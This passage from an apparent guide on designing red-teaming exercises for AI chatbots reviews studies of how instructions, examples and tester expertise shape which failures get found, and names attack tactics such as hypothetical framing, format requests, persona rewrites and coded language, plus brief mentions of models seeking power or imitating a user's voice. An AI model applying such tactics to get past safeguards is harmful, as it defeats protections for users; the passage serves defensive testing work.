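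Weidinger and colleagues used at most five parts per task and never combined more than two demographic labels, because each addition gives the red-teamer more to keep in mind. They don't report how performance changed with the number of parts, so the limit of five is untested. They also expect a fixed assignment to make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest letting them treat it as a starting point they can depart from.

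### What 22,500 simulated attacks show

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied the instructions themselves. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human red-teamers and 190 were automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. Four concern the content and length of the text:

- how specific it is about the subject area
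- how long it is
- whether it gives examples
- whether it defines harm.

The other nine concern the participants' expertise, the system under attack, the permitted actions, the red-teamer's role, the method of evaluation, the format of the results, the limits on time and other resources, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives. Some human exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of professional work. The instructions for two exercises may have almost nothing in common, even when both target the same harm in the same system.

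To see whether the differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five real instructions written for people. They came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For loss of autonomy, the lowest level named only that harm, the middle level named copyright loss, and the highest added a specific request for a long passage from a named novel.

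The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and revised them with an automated method that uses the target's replies. The targets were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gave 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
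|---|---|
| Specificity: low / medium / high | 0.183 / 0.161 / 0.173 |
| Length: short / medium / long | 0.180 / 0.149 / 0.192 |
| Examples: with / without | 0.217 / 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 0.151 / 0.187 |

Even for automated attackers, the experiment can't show that instructions should include examples, leave out definitions and avoid a medium length, although this table might suggest it.

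Feffer and colleagues did vary specificity deliberately, but the effect was small. The lowest level of specificity produced about two more successes per hundred attacks than the middle one. The partial recovery at the highest level came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227. For the other two harms, it fell at each step. The levels also differ in more than specificity. For physical harm, the middle level is loss of life, which is more serious as well as narrower, and models may have stronger safeguards against it.

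The study did not vary length, examples and definitions independently. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute originals had examples, so the large difference in the table compares those two documents with three that differ in many other ways. Anthropic's examples were topics to try, not worked attacks. KAIST's red-teamers had cards with suggested strategies, which did not count as examples.

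Gray Swan's instruction was meant for security professionals testing computer systems. In the version rewritten for copyright loss, the red-teamer's first step is to scan for exposed code repositories and cloud storage, which does not suit an attack on a chatbot. This version is in the group without examples, and it is also the medium-length instruction Feffer and colleagues use to illustrate the effect of length. Its poor fit with the task could therefore account for some of the lower success in both comparisons.

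The result on definitions is weaker still. The language model received a definition of the harm every time it rewrote an instruction. The published copyright versions of the Anthropic and KAIST instructions both include that definition, although both are counted as having no definition. At least part of the comparison between instructions with and without definitions therefore compares instructions that all have them.

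Feffer and colleagues also repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model and report that the main findings held, but the detailed results support this less well. When they analysed this model alone as the target, length had no significant effect (p = 0.33), although it had been the strongest predictor in the main experiment. When the frontier model wrote the attacks, the main tests for examples and definitions became significant only after they removed the term that accounts for other differences between the five original documents. They removed it because it overlaps with those two properties, but without it the analysis treats thousands of attacks derived from five documents as much more independent than they are.

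Feffer and colleagues' comparison between instructions and models needs similar caution. They conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In their main analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These figures were close only because the first five targets were similarly easy to attack. Adding the frontier model as a sixth target increased the variation between targets so much that the figure for models rose to about 5.7.

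Feffer and colleagues measured the success rate but did not count how many failure types each instruction produced, so even a flawless version of this experiment would leave the main question open. An example could raise the success rate by giving the attacker a good pattern to repeat, but that repetition might also reduce the range of failures found.

The attackers were also language models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that giving a model a definition of harm may make it more likely to refuse, an effect with no obvious counterpart in a willing human red-teamer. They also say that simulations can't replace research with people.

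Their more general advice doesn't depend on the size of these effects. They ask organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them on the thirteen dimensions, because readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing what the red-teamers were told to look for. They also point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that no one was asked to find.

### "Requirements" and "be creative"

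Small changes in wording can affect people too, at least when they design software. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave postgraduate students a list of 25 desired features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design. Some students read the features as "ideas", for example that the system "might" measure calorie intake. The others read them as "requirements" that the system "shall" meet. The first experiment had 42 students in the United Kingdom. The second had 34 students in Finland and also put the requirements in order of priority.

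Two judges scored the anonymised designs from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality.

| Average score | Ideas | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, first experiment | 3.43 | 2.67 |
| Practicality, first experiment | 2.52 | 3.48 |
| Originality, second experiment | 3.06 | 2.06 |
| Practicality, second experiment | 1.94 | 3.12 |

The word "requirements" made designs less original and more practical in both experiments. The differences are large, but the samples are too small to estimate them precisely. If someone picks one design at random from each group in the first experiment, the chance that the "ideas" design is the more original one is 49 percentage points higher than the chance that it is the less original one (95% confidence interval 13 to 74).

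Mohanani and colleagues suspected that fixation on the listed features explained the link between wording and originality. Students who read "requirements" rated the list as more important for their design, but controlling for this rating hardly weakened the link (the correlation went from −0.43 to −0.40). The data therefore don't support the explanation, though it remains possible because a single question about importance is a crude measure of fixation.

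To look for the mechanism, a follow-up, *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues, 2021), had 42 software designers work in pairs. Feffer and colleagues cite it as evidence of a trade-off between the amount of information in a brief and the diversity of the results.

If the effect carries over to red-teaming, testers given a list of harms they "must" cover would produce solid but conventional attacks, while those given a list of things that "might" go wrong would produce stranger ones, and perhaps more that fail. This is a guess, because the experiments used a design task. They also scored each design separately, so they didn't measure how varied the designs were as a group, and a whole team could have the same unusual idea. Rather than simply rename requirements as ideas, Mohanani and colleagues would keep the word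 "requirements" for features that are important and well supported by evidence, and present doubtful ones in a way that invites people to question them.

Organisers also often just ask people to be creative. Feffer and colleagues trace the research on this instruction to Christensen and colleagues, who found in 1957 that it made people's responses more creative. Chen and colleagues (2005) later found that the effect differs between tasks. Nusbaum and colleagues (2014) found that it depends on the rest of the instructions, such as how they define creativity or whether they stress the number of ideas (fluency). Asking people to be creative may therefore change the quality of their ideas, the number, or both.

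Telling red-teamers to "be creative" is ambiguous, because it could mean new wording, a new tactic or a new failure type. Some of Anthropic's workers received this encouragement and still kept filling in the same template. Every worker received it, so there is no comparison group to show whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to stop these workers from repeating themselves. Asking for "a failure that does not fit any type on this list" at least makes clear that the failure type should be new.

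### Turning a vague instruction into a grid

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot gives six red-teamers this instruction: "Try to make the chatbot give harmful answers. Be creative." The budget covers 60 tasks, ten per person. A small grid could replace the instruction for 48 of the tasks and leave the other 12 unrestricted.

| Part of the assignment | Values | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
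| Failure type | Wrong dose; missed emergency; manipulation; invented reference | The grid |
| Person asking | Adult patient; parent of a sick infant; carer for an elderly relative | The grid |
| Approach | Ordinary question; deliberate attempt to provoke the failure | The grid |
| Topic | Any illness or medicine | The red-teamer |

The grid has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and each is used twice, which makes 48 tasks. The developer shuffles the tasks and gives eight to each person. One task might read: "Find out whether the chatbot misses an emergency. Write as the parent of a sick infant asking an ordinary question. Choose the illness yourself and write it down before you start. Report any other failure you come across." The grid includes ordinary questions because so many of the failures that users flagged involved no attack.

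This design borrows from STAR but has fewer parts to keep in mind. It gives each failure type 12 tasks, enough to ensure that nobody overlooks it but too few for a precise failure rate. Two tasks per combination can't show whether the chatbot treats parents worse than carers on one particular failure. If the developer needs that comparison, they would do better to drop some values and repeat the remaining combinations many more times.

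Each person also gets two free tasks, with a more specific request than "be creative": "Look for a harmful or useless answer of a kind we might not have thought of. Write one line on what you are trying and why." The red-teamer should do one free task before seeing the grid, because the four listed types could themselves cause fixation, and the other at the end, when they know the chatbot better. A specialist, such as a paediatric nurse, could get more free tasks and treat the assigned ones as starting points.

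The developer should analyse the assigned and free tasks separately. The grid spreads the assigned attempts evenly, so only the free tasks can show what red-teamers try when they choose for themselves. If a free task reveals a new failure type, the developer can add it to the next grid.

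## Deciding whether to show examples

A grid can list a failure type without showing what it looks like. Suppose the medical chatbot tells the parent of a feverish newborn, "You could see a doctor if you're worried." A new red-teamer may not know whether this counts as a missed emergency. One worked example would make that clear, but the red-teamer might then spend the day writing prompts about feverish newborns.

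Research on red-teaming gives little direct help in deciding whether to show examples. In Feffer and colleagues' study, simulated attackers succeeded more often when their instructions contained examples, but those instructions also differed in other ways, and nobody counted the failure types. Most experiments with people come from design research.

### Narrower and deeper at once

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) pooled 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* to find out when examples help and when they cause fixation. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of solution, but their ideas were more novel and of higher quality. Novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common, so a single uncommon example helped most.

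Ideas can become more novel but less varied, because novelty is judged for each idea and variety across the whole set. Suppose a red-teamer has time for ten attempts on the medical chatbot. Without seeing an example, she makes two attempts each on doses, emergencies, invented references, manipulation and privacy, all of which most people would try early on. A colleague, also with ten attempts, first reads about an unusual failure in which the chatbot forgot an allergy that the patient had mentioned twenty messages earlier. He spends eight attempts on other things it might forget, such as a pregnancy or a second medicine, and two on doses. By the eighth attempt, he has run out of obvious ideas and tests whether the chatbot confuses the patient with her sister. His attempts are more unusual than hers, but their effective number of types is only about 1.5, compared with 5 for hers.

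Sio and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A single uncommon example may encourage people to search one remote part of a problem thoroughly instead of moving between parts.

The gain in novelty may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Some researchers score an idea as novel if few other participants had it, so people who copy an uncommon example score well because the control group seldom thinks of it. The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and may simply mean that the examples contained good features worth copying.

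Loss of variety should also count for more in red-teaming than it does in most of these studies. A design team needs only one good bicycle rack, so it loses little if it never considers the alternatives. But the developer of a medical chatbot needs to know about every serious kind of failure, and finding ten ingenious memory failures doesn't make up for failing to discover that the chatbot misses emergencies.

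Other experiments suggest that the choice of example matters. *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) describes one by Agogué and colleagues. Compared with a control group, people who saw a solution with an original element produced more original ideas, while people who saw a routine solution produced fewer and less creative ideas.

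The case for uncommon examples rests mainly on the meta-analysis and on Agogué's experiment. Howard and colleagues believe their results support it too, because the bicycle rack, which they consider the most routine of their three examples, caused a lot of fixation. But their published counts show slightly more fixation per design on the measuring cup under the same conditions (30 copied elements in 27 designs, against 35 in 35 for the rack).

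### Telling people not to copy

A coordinator who needs an example could add a warning not to copy it. Experiments on such warnings have given conflicting results.

In 1993 Smith, Ward and Schumacher showed one group examples, told them that examples restrict creativity, and asked for different ideas. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly report in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* that this group copied as much as people who saw the examples without any instruction. A third group, told that the examples were great ideas and that theirs should be similar, copied more. All three groups used the examples' features more than people who had seen no examples. Smith and colleagues concluded that people copied because they couldn't forget what they had seen, not because they thought they should.

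In Chrysikou and Weisberg's 2005 experiment, by contrast, telling people to avoid repeating the example's flaws reduced copying, but only telling them that the example had flaws did not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then tested a range of instructions on 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge. The students had ten minutes to write down ways for a growing child to avoid needing a series of larger bicycles. Some saw a sketch of an example, which was a modular bike with swappable parts in the first experiment and a telescopic bike with extendable parts in the second. A single group that saw no sketch served as the comparison for both experiments. The percentages in the table come from the published counts.

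| Instruction about the example | Ideas per person, first experiment | Ideas other than bikes, first experiment | Ideas with a feature of the modular bike | Ideas with a feature of the telescopic bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example shown | 2.4 | 40% | 12% | 36% |
| Make sure you do not use its features | 1.5 | 15% | 8% | 64% |
| Avoid using its features | 1.3 | 11% | 23% | 38% |
| No instruction | 1.5 | 10% | 10% | 36% |
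| Consider using its features | 1.4 | 5% | 42% | 64% |
| Make sure you use its features | 1.5 | 16% | 56% | 62% |

Encouragement increased copying, but the two warnings together made no reliable difference. One reason is that there was little copying to prevent, since students who saw an example without any instruction used its features about as often as students who had never seen it. The results are too inconsistent to show that forbidding something makes people do it. For the telescopic bike, the copying rate was 64 per cent under the strict ban and 38 per cent under the milder warning, but for the modular bike it was only 8 per cent under the same strict ban.

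The example had a larger effect on the kinds of idea that students considered. Those without an example produced 40 bike ideas and 27 others, such as different means of transport. Whatever their instructions, the groups that saw the modular bike each produced 31 to 36 bike ideas but only two to seven others. Similarly, a red-teamer told not to repeat an example about ibuprofen doses might obey by moving on to paracetamol doses, and never think of another failure type.

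An example may even make people less likely to think of its closest alternatives. Students encouraged to use the telescopic bike's features produced about half as many modular ideas as those given no instruction (0.16 versus 0.35 per person). Vasconcelos and colleagues call this design diversion, but they noticed the difference only after the planned analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

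The experiments probably overstate the harm somewhat. The sheet introduced the sketch as an example of how to present ideas, which students may have taken as a hint to draw a bike. Sketches also invite detail, which may account for some of the missing ideas. Ten minutes is short for a study of this kind, and people tend to reach unusual ideas later in a session.

### Teaching people about fixation

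Howard and colleagues tried a lecture instead of a warning. Twelve teams of four master's students in Denmark worked on three of Jansson and Smith's problems for twenty minutes each, with a flawed example every time. After the first problem, they heard a lecture on how the brain makes associations and how this can lead to fixation. Before the third, they learned the "bad ideas" method, in which people deliberately invent bad ideas and then try to turn them into good ones.

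The teams tackled the problems in different orders, so the published counts can be compared for each problem. The table gives the number of elements copied from the example per design. A design could contain more than one copied element.

| Problem | Before the lecture | After the lecture | With the bad ideas method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
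| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Copying fell after the lecture on all three problems, and the overall drop was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The number of designs hardly changed, from 86 to 89, so the teams didn't avoid copying by producing less. The bad ideas method gave worse results than the lecture alone and reduced the number of designs to 80, perhaps because it took time to apply or the teams were tired.

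These figures may overstate the lecture's effect. Every team heard the lecture after the first problem, so practice could also explain the improvement. The teams also counted the copied elements themselves, at the end of the day, when they knew what the lecture was meant to achieve. A comparison group that spent the same time on an unrelated lecture would have made the result much more convincing.

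### Why the warnings gave different results

The studies gave people different instructions. Chrysikou and Weisberg told participants to avoid particular flaws, which participants could check for in their own designs. "Avoid using features from this example" is harder to follow, because a bike designer can hardly avoid wheels and a frame. Smith, Ward and Schumacher asked only for ideas that were different, and participants could interpret "different" as they liked.

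Whether a warning works also depends on how much people copy without one. The flawed examples in Chrysikou and Weisberg's experiments caused clear fixation, which a good instruction could reduce. In Cambridge, the sketches caused hardly any extra copying of features unless students were encouraged to copy. A low level of copying can't explain the 1993 result, though, because people who saw those examples copied more than the control group, and the instruction still failed.

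The studies also use different measures. A study that counts copied flaws can report success even if everyone is still designing the same kind of object. Howard's lecture reduced the copying of features, but it may or may not have led teams to consider more kinds of solution.

For a red team, a specific warning seems worth including because it takes only one sentence and may prevent near-duplicates, but it shouldn't be the main safeguard against a narrow search. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that positive instructions work better than negative ones, which favours assigning a different failure type over forbidding the one in the example. Their evidence is that people copied when told to, so applying the conclusion to new failure types is an inference.

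### Examples in instructions for crowdworkers

Many datasets for testing language models come from crowdworkers who write test items, such as questions about a short passage. These datasets often contain recurring patterns, which researchers have tended to attribute to the writers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that this bias begins in the dataset creators' instructions. The annotators in the title invent test items, so their work resembles red-teaming more than labelling.

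Suppose the instructions for people writing a reading test contain three sample questions, and all three ask "How many...?" If the writers then produce mostly counting questions, hiring new writers won't help, because they will read the same samples.

A match between the samples and the finished dataset doesn't prove that the samples caused the pattern. A creator who wants counting questions will include some as samples in the instructions, but writers who understand the task would produce them even without the samples.

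*Don't Blame the Annotator* also lists remedies from earlier projects. Some gave writers only minimal information, to stimulate their imagination and avoid recurring patterns. Others gave writers feedback while they worked, or had experts assess the items between rounds of writing. A red team could combine the first two by giving its members a short definition of failure at the start and pointing out repetition as it appears.

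### Suggestions from a language model

A language model can supply examples that fit what the red-teamer is trying at the time. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, based on an automated method that an earlier paper, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), also describes. The red-teamer writes a persona, a short description of a person, and the model rewrites a test request as that person might phrase it. The red-teamer can then edit the result or ask for suggested changes.

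Eleven practitioners who evaluate generative AI tried the tool. They spent about ten minutes changing requests by hand, then ten minutes with a fixed menu of risks and attack styles, then thirty minutes with personas. The requests that the model wrote from their own personas surprised all of them, and they said they would not have thought of those directions. Several found the suggestions most useful when they kept returning to the same ideas. One read a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and came up with an approach based on professional urgency, which the model had not proposed.

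This is encouraging, because it shows people using a suggestion as a starting point for something else. But Deng and colleagues didn't count how many failure types people tried with and without the tool. Participants also always used the personas last, after they had practised, and had three times as long with them as with either of the other methods. Impressions are also a poor test of fixation, since people may not notice that a suggestion has narrowed their thinking.

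The number of further edits a participant made to the model's requests correlated strongly with successful attacks (r = 0.79), while the number of personas correlated negatively (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining requests is more productive than writing more personas. This is tentative because there were only eleven participants, and some correlation is expected because each edit is another chance to succeed. The advice also concerns the yield of successful attacks, and a participant who wrote many personas may have explored more directions while succeeding less often.

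Tests without human red-teamers give some idea of what happens when all the suggestions come from the same source. Deng and colleagues added personas to an existing automated attack method and ran it against six models. They scored diversity by how little the wording of the requests overlapped.

| Personas used by the automated method | Attack success rate | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
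| One fixed expert, a historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Newly generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Newly generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The fixed expert was the most successful but made the wording slightly less varied. A second fixed expert, a political strategist, lowered diversity further, to 0.553. Newly generated personas increased both success and diversity. This suggests that a tool should keep changing its suggestions. However, different wording can still lead to the same failure type, and human red-teamers might respond differently.

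### Expanding a collection of human attacks

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, used language models to multiply human-written attacks on image generators. The attacks were innocent-looking requests that produced harmful pictures. The researchers took 1,000 of these requests, divided equally between bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and identified seven tactics from the attackers' notes. Four language models then rewrote every request using each tactic. An algorithm kept the four most dissimilar results per tactic, which gave 27,650 new requests after some refusals.

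The human requests mentioned 58 different places, and the expanded collection mentioned 535. Quaye and colleagues present this as a dramatic gain in diversity, but the expanded collection is almost 28 times as large, and one of the seven tactics was to replace one place with another.

They also compared the human requests with 1,050 that the models wrote from the tactics alone, without human requests to build on. This comparison is fairer because the two sets are closer in size. The models' requests named 130 places, more than twice as many as the human ones. But a seventh of the models' requests came from the tactic of changing places, so the comparison still favours the models.

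More usefully, the method can combine tactics and harms in ways that people hadn't. In the human collection, attacks involving sex and violence used coded language and visual similarity, but attacks involving stereotypes and hate didn't use them systematically. The models could fill these gaps because someone had listed the tactics and harms and noticed which combinations were missing, but they still worked within the same four kinds of harm. Quaye and colleagues warn that if the original requests lack variety, the expansion may repeat their biases and miss unexpected weaknesses.

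Nobody showed the expanded requests to human red-teamers in this study. If a coordinator did, 28 rewritten versions of one request might have the same effect as 28 copies of one example. Showing people the empty combinations and letting them write the requests themselves would probably be better.

### Automated attackers can narrow too

An automated attacker that learns from its successes can develop a problem similar to a red-teamer's habit. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another. Training rewarded the attacker only for successful attacks and made those attacks more likely. The defender also learned to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava ran this process three times, updating the attacker 24 times in each run.

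To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, converted each attack into an embedding, and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. By the end, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from between 0 and 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

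In two of the three runs, variety rose at first and fell only after several updates. The preferred tactics also changed. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14 per cent of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63 per cent in the last three. Asking for the content in another format fell from 53 to 16 per cent.

The average distance between attacks doesn't show how evenly an attacker uses its tactics. At the last update, one run relied on hypothetical framing for 79 per cent of its successes, for an effective number of about 1.6 tactics. Another run divided its successes mainly among four tactics, for an effective number of about 3.9. The average distance had fallen by nearly the same amount in both runs.

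Tava decided to stop training after seeing results that suggested narrowing, so the statistical tests may be too favourable. The attacks had also become longer, and longer attacks tended to score as more similar even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32 per cent. The experiment had no run with a different reward, so it can't isolate the cause, although a reward for success alone gives the attacker no reason to keep its attacks varied.

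These results concern a training algorithm and don't show how people become fixated. They matter here because a coordinator might take suggestions from an attacker trained this way. Its most successful attacks could all use the same tactic, and red-teamers who read them might adopt it too. A coordinator should check how varied the suggestions are before showing them to anyone. Including suggestions from before training, or from separate runs, might help, but nobody has tested this with human red-teamers.

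### Four options for a coordinator

The coordinator can show no examples, one uncommon example, several examples of very different types, or examples only after people have made a first attempt.

| Option | Evidence from people | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Sio and colleagues found that people covered more categories without examples. | Red-teamers would also search more widely, and newcomers would still recognise a failure. |
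| One uncommon example | Sio and colleagues found the largest gains in novelty and quality. | The gains would be worth the loss of variety in a search for failures. |
| Several examples of distant types | Perttula and Liikkanen expected quite different examples to prevent copying. | Almost all of it, since this was a prediction and the meta-analysis found smaller gains from more examples. |
| Examples after a first attempt | Perttula and Liikkanen found that people who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories than those who saw them after twenty minutes. | The same delay would help red-teamers, and twenty minutes would be long enough. |

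Delaying the examples seems the best default. Red-teamers can then record their own ideas before seeing any examples, and the coordinator can compare attempts from before and after. Howard and colleagues describe earlier industry research that also supports a delay. Seeing ideas from previous projects after thirty minutes of brainstorming helped people produce more ideas and more appropriate ones. Participants saw all the examples late, though, so the research can't establish whether showing them at the start would have been worse. Perttula and Liikkanen's comparison is more direct, but common ideas in the examples could have produced part of the difference.

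A first attempt without examples won't help a newcomer who can't tell a failure from an acceptable answer. The coordinator could explain the standard in words or use an example from an unrelated system. For instance, a travel chatbot that sends someone to the wrong airport shows how to describe and record a serious error without suggesting a medical failure. The benefit of unrelated examples is an inference, and they could still influence what people look for. The airport example might lead people to think of factual errors and overlook manipulation.

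One uncommon example suits a red-teamer who has run out of ideas or whose task is to explore an odd weakness in depth. A team can also benefit from this narrowing by giving each member a different example. If six people receive six distant failures, each may search narrowly while the team still covers many kinds of failure. The meta-analysis supports the claim that each person would search narrowly, but no study here tested whether the team would cover more as a result. Using different examples also limits the harm if the coordinator chooses badly, since a misleading example would affect only one person.

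For the medical chatbot, the six red-teamers could start with a one-paragraph definition of a harmful answer and the airport example, and do their first free task without seeing what their colleagues have found. Halfway through the assigned tasks, each could read one unusual failure from a different part of the chatbot's work and be asked to look for a failure with a different cause. If the log includes these examples, the coordinator can trace a later cluster of forgotten allergies to its source.

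## Choosing who searches

An organiser can vary what red-teamers look for by giving them different examples, but also by recruiting people who know different things. For a medical chatbot, the obvious recruits are doctors and pharmacists, who can recognise a wrong dose that a layperson might accept. They have also spent years learning which mistakes to expect, so they may find a wider range of failures than other people would, or only more failures of the familiar types.

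### When knowledge acts as a mental set

*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) reports an experiment in which 24 students solved word puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to find a word that forms a familiar phrase with each of three given words. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

Some puzzles began with a word that is also a baseball term. For example, "plate", "broken" and "shot" make a baseball fan think of "home", which fits the first two (home plate, broken home) but not "shot". The answer is "glass". In other puzzles, the baseball answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each group solved.

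| Knowledge of baseball | Neutral puzzles | Baseball answer correct | Baseball answer misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| High | 50 | 38 | 15 |

The fans did just as well on the neutral puzzles, so they weren't worse solvers in general. On the misleading ones, they gave a wrong baseball answer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the other group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

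The experiment was small, with twelve students per group and five misleading puzzles per student, so the main result compares about 9 solved puzzles out of 60 with 24 out of 60. The fans weren't experts either, since they needed only 15 correct answers out of 45 on a baseball quiz to count as knowledgeable. Their knowledge also brought no benefit when the baseball answer was right, because everyone in the study knew the terms. A pharmacist who tests a chatbot knows things that other testers don't, so the experiment shows the drawback of expertise without its main advantage.

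In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) developed the idea in three experiments and collected similar cases from working life. After reading a new tax rule that disallowed some standard deductions, expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the bidding. In both cases, a well-practised routine no longer suited the task. Someone who has tested websites for years may have the same trouble with a chatbot, although neither study involved red-teaming.

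This kind of fixation also seems harder to remove. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge didn't help. A break between attempts helped novices, but fans improved only when they received hints about the solution during the break. Wiley had predicted something like this. The influence of a recent example can fade during a break, but a fan's own knowledge becomes active again as soon as the puzzle reappears. A warning or a break is therefore unlikely to widen a red-team specialist's search.

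### Experts who think they are looking elsewhere

Chess players can fixate on a familiar solution without knowing it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave strong players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

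Testers' own accounts of what they looked for can be unreliable. A specialist may sincerely report having looked beyond doses without having done so. For red-teamers, the log of attempts is better evidence. An annotator's log contains only labels, so it shows little of what the annotator considered and dismissed.

In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, Linsey and colleagues (2010) tested for fixation in people who should have known to avoid it. The participants taught engineering design, and many had studied how designers think. They were asked to invent a device for shelling peanuts. One group saw an example solution, a second saw none, and a third saw the example along with material meant to counter fixation on it, such as analogies and other sources of energy.

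The academics who saw only the example became fixated on it and were only partly aware of the effect. The extra material reduced the fixation. Unlike a warning, it gave people other starting points, much as the hints did for Wiley's baseball fans. A list of neglected users or situations might do the same for a specialist red-teamer, but this is a guess based on a design task.

Expertise doesn't make people less inventive in general. *Mathematical expertise* reports that experts in mathematics were more creative than other people on mathematical tasks, and no more or less creative on verbal and visual ones. This fits with Wiley's result, because the answers to her misleading puzzles lay outside baseball, while the mathematicians did best within their own field. A pharmacist may find dosing errors that non-experts would miss, but not think to check whether the chatbot flatters patients into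 ignoring their doctor.

### Pairing a specialist with a newcomer

If specialists need outside prompting, a partner who knows less might provide it. Wiley and Jolly tested this with pairs of students who solved ten of the misleading baseball puzzles together, saying their guesses aloud. They tested seven pairs of each kind.

Wiley and Jolly compared each result with the sum of what the two partners would typically solve alone, which was about four puzzles for a novice and two for a fan. This assumes that partners never solve the same puzzle. If they solve puzzles independently, a mixed pair has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of missing each puzzle and should solve 5.2 out of ten. The table includes both predictions.

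| Pair | Sum of solo scores | Forecast if independent | Solved by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two novices | 8 | 6.4 | about 6 |
| Novice and fan | 6 | 5.2 | about 8 |
| Two fans | 4 | 3.6 | about 6 |

The mixed pairs did best, with the fan and the novice each contributing roughly half of the correct answers. Pairs that included a fan were more likely to say the baseball answer out loud, and Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing it helped the fan recognise that it didn't work and move on.

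But pairs of two fans also beat their forecast, so talking to any partner may help. The solo scores came from earlier experiments, and the pairs may have had easier conditions. The pairs solved nearly all the neutral puzzles, compared with only half for students working alone in 1997. Those students had thirty seconds once the third word appeared, while the pairs had two minutes.

Comparing the pairs with each other avoids this problem, but the result is weak. Mixed pairs did not do significantly better than pairs of fans (p = 0.10). Wiley and Jolly report that mixed pairs did significantly better than pairs of novices, but their test statistic passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. They also note that the students came from a small campus where many knew each other, which may have made cooperation easier.

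Pairing takes so little effort that a red team could try it without better evidence. For example, a pharmacist and a parent could spend the first half hour together on an open-ended task, with the pharmacist saying each idea aloud before typing it. Pairing helps if the parent notices that every idea involves a drug and asks why.

### How OpenAI selects outside testers

AI companies seldom pair people in this way, but some do recruit for variety. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does it. Staff start with threat modelling, in which they list what could go wrong and decide which areas matter most. Each area ideally comes with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". The company then looks for people who can test those areas.

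OpenAI selects different testers for different products. For the language model GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and biased pictures mattered more. Ahmad and colleagues also list profession, education, gender, age, location and language as ways a group of testers can vary.

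Staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, since they know the model and have seen the earliest results. If they then recruit an expert for each area on their list, even a team that looks diverse will have nobody chosen to look for failure types the staff didn't foresee.

To limit this, OpenAI lets outside testers narrow or broaden the areas they test once they start, and it often gives open-ended instructions to those exploring new risks. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Red-teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for the problem. A list of familiar chatbot harms might easily have omitted it. But without a comparison group, it's impossible to say whether the testers' backgrounds helped them find it or whether anyone who talked to the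 model for long enough would have noticed.

Ahmad and colleagues expect specialists to become more necessary as models improve, because judging an advanced answer takes more knowledge. That is a good reason to hire a chemist to assess advice about chemistry, but it does not show that a team of only specialists would search more broadly. Their paper, which is the company's own account of its practice, does not compare what different kinds of testers found.

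### What experts and lay people find

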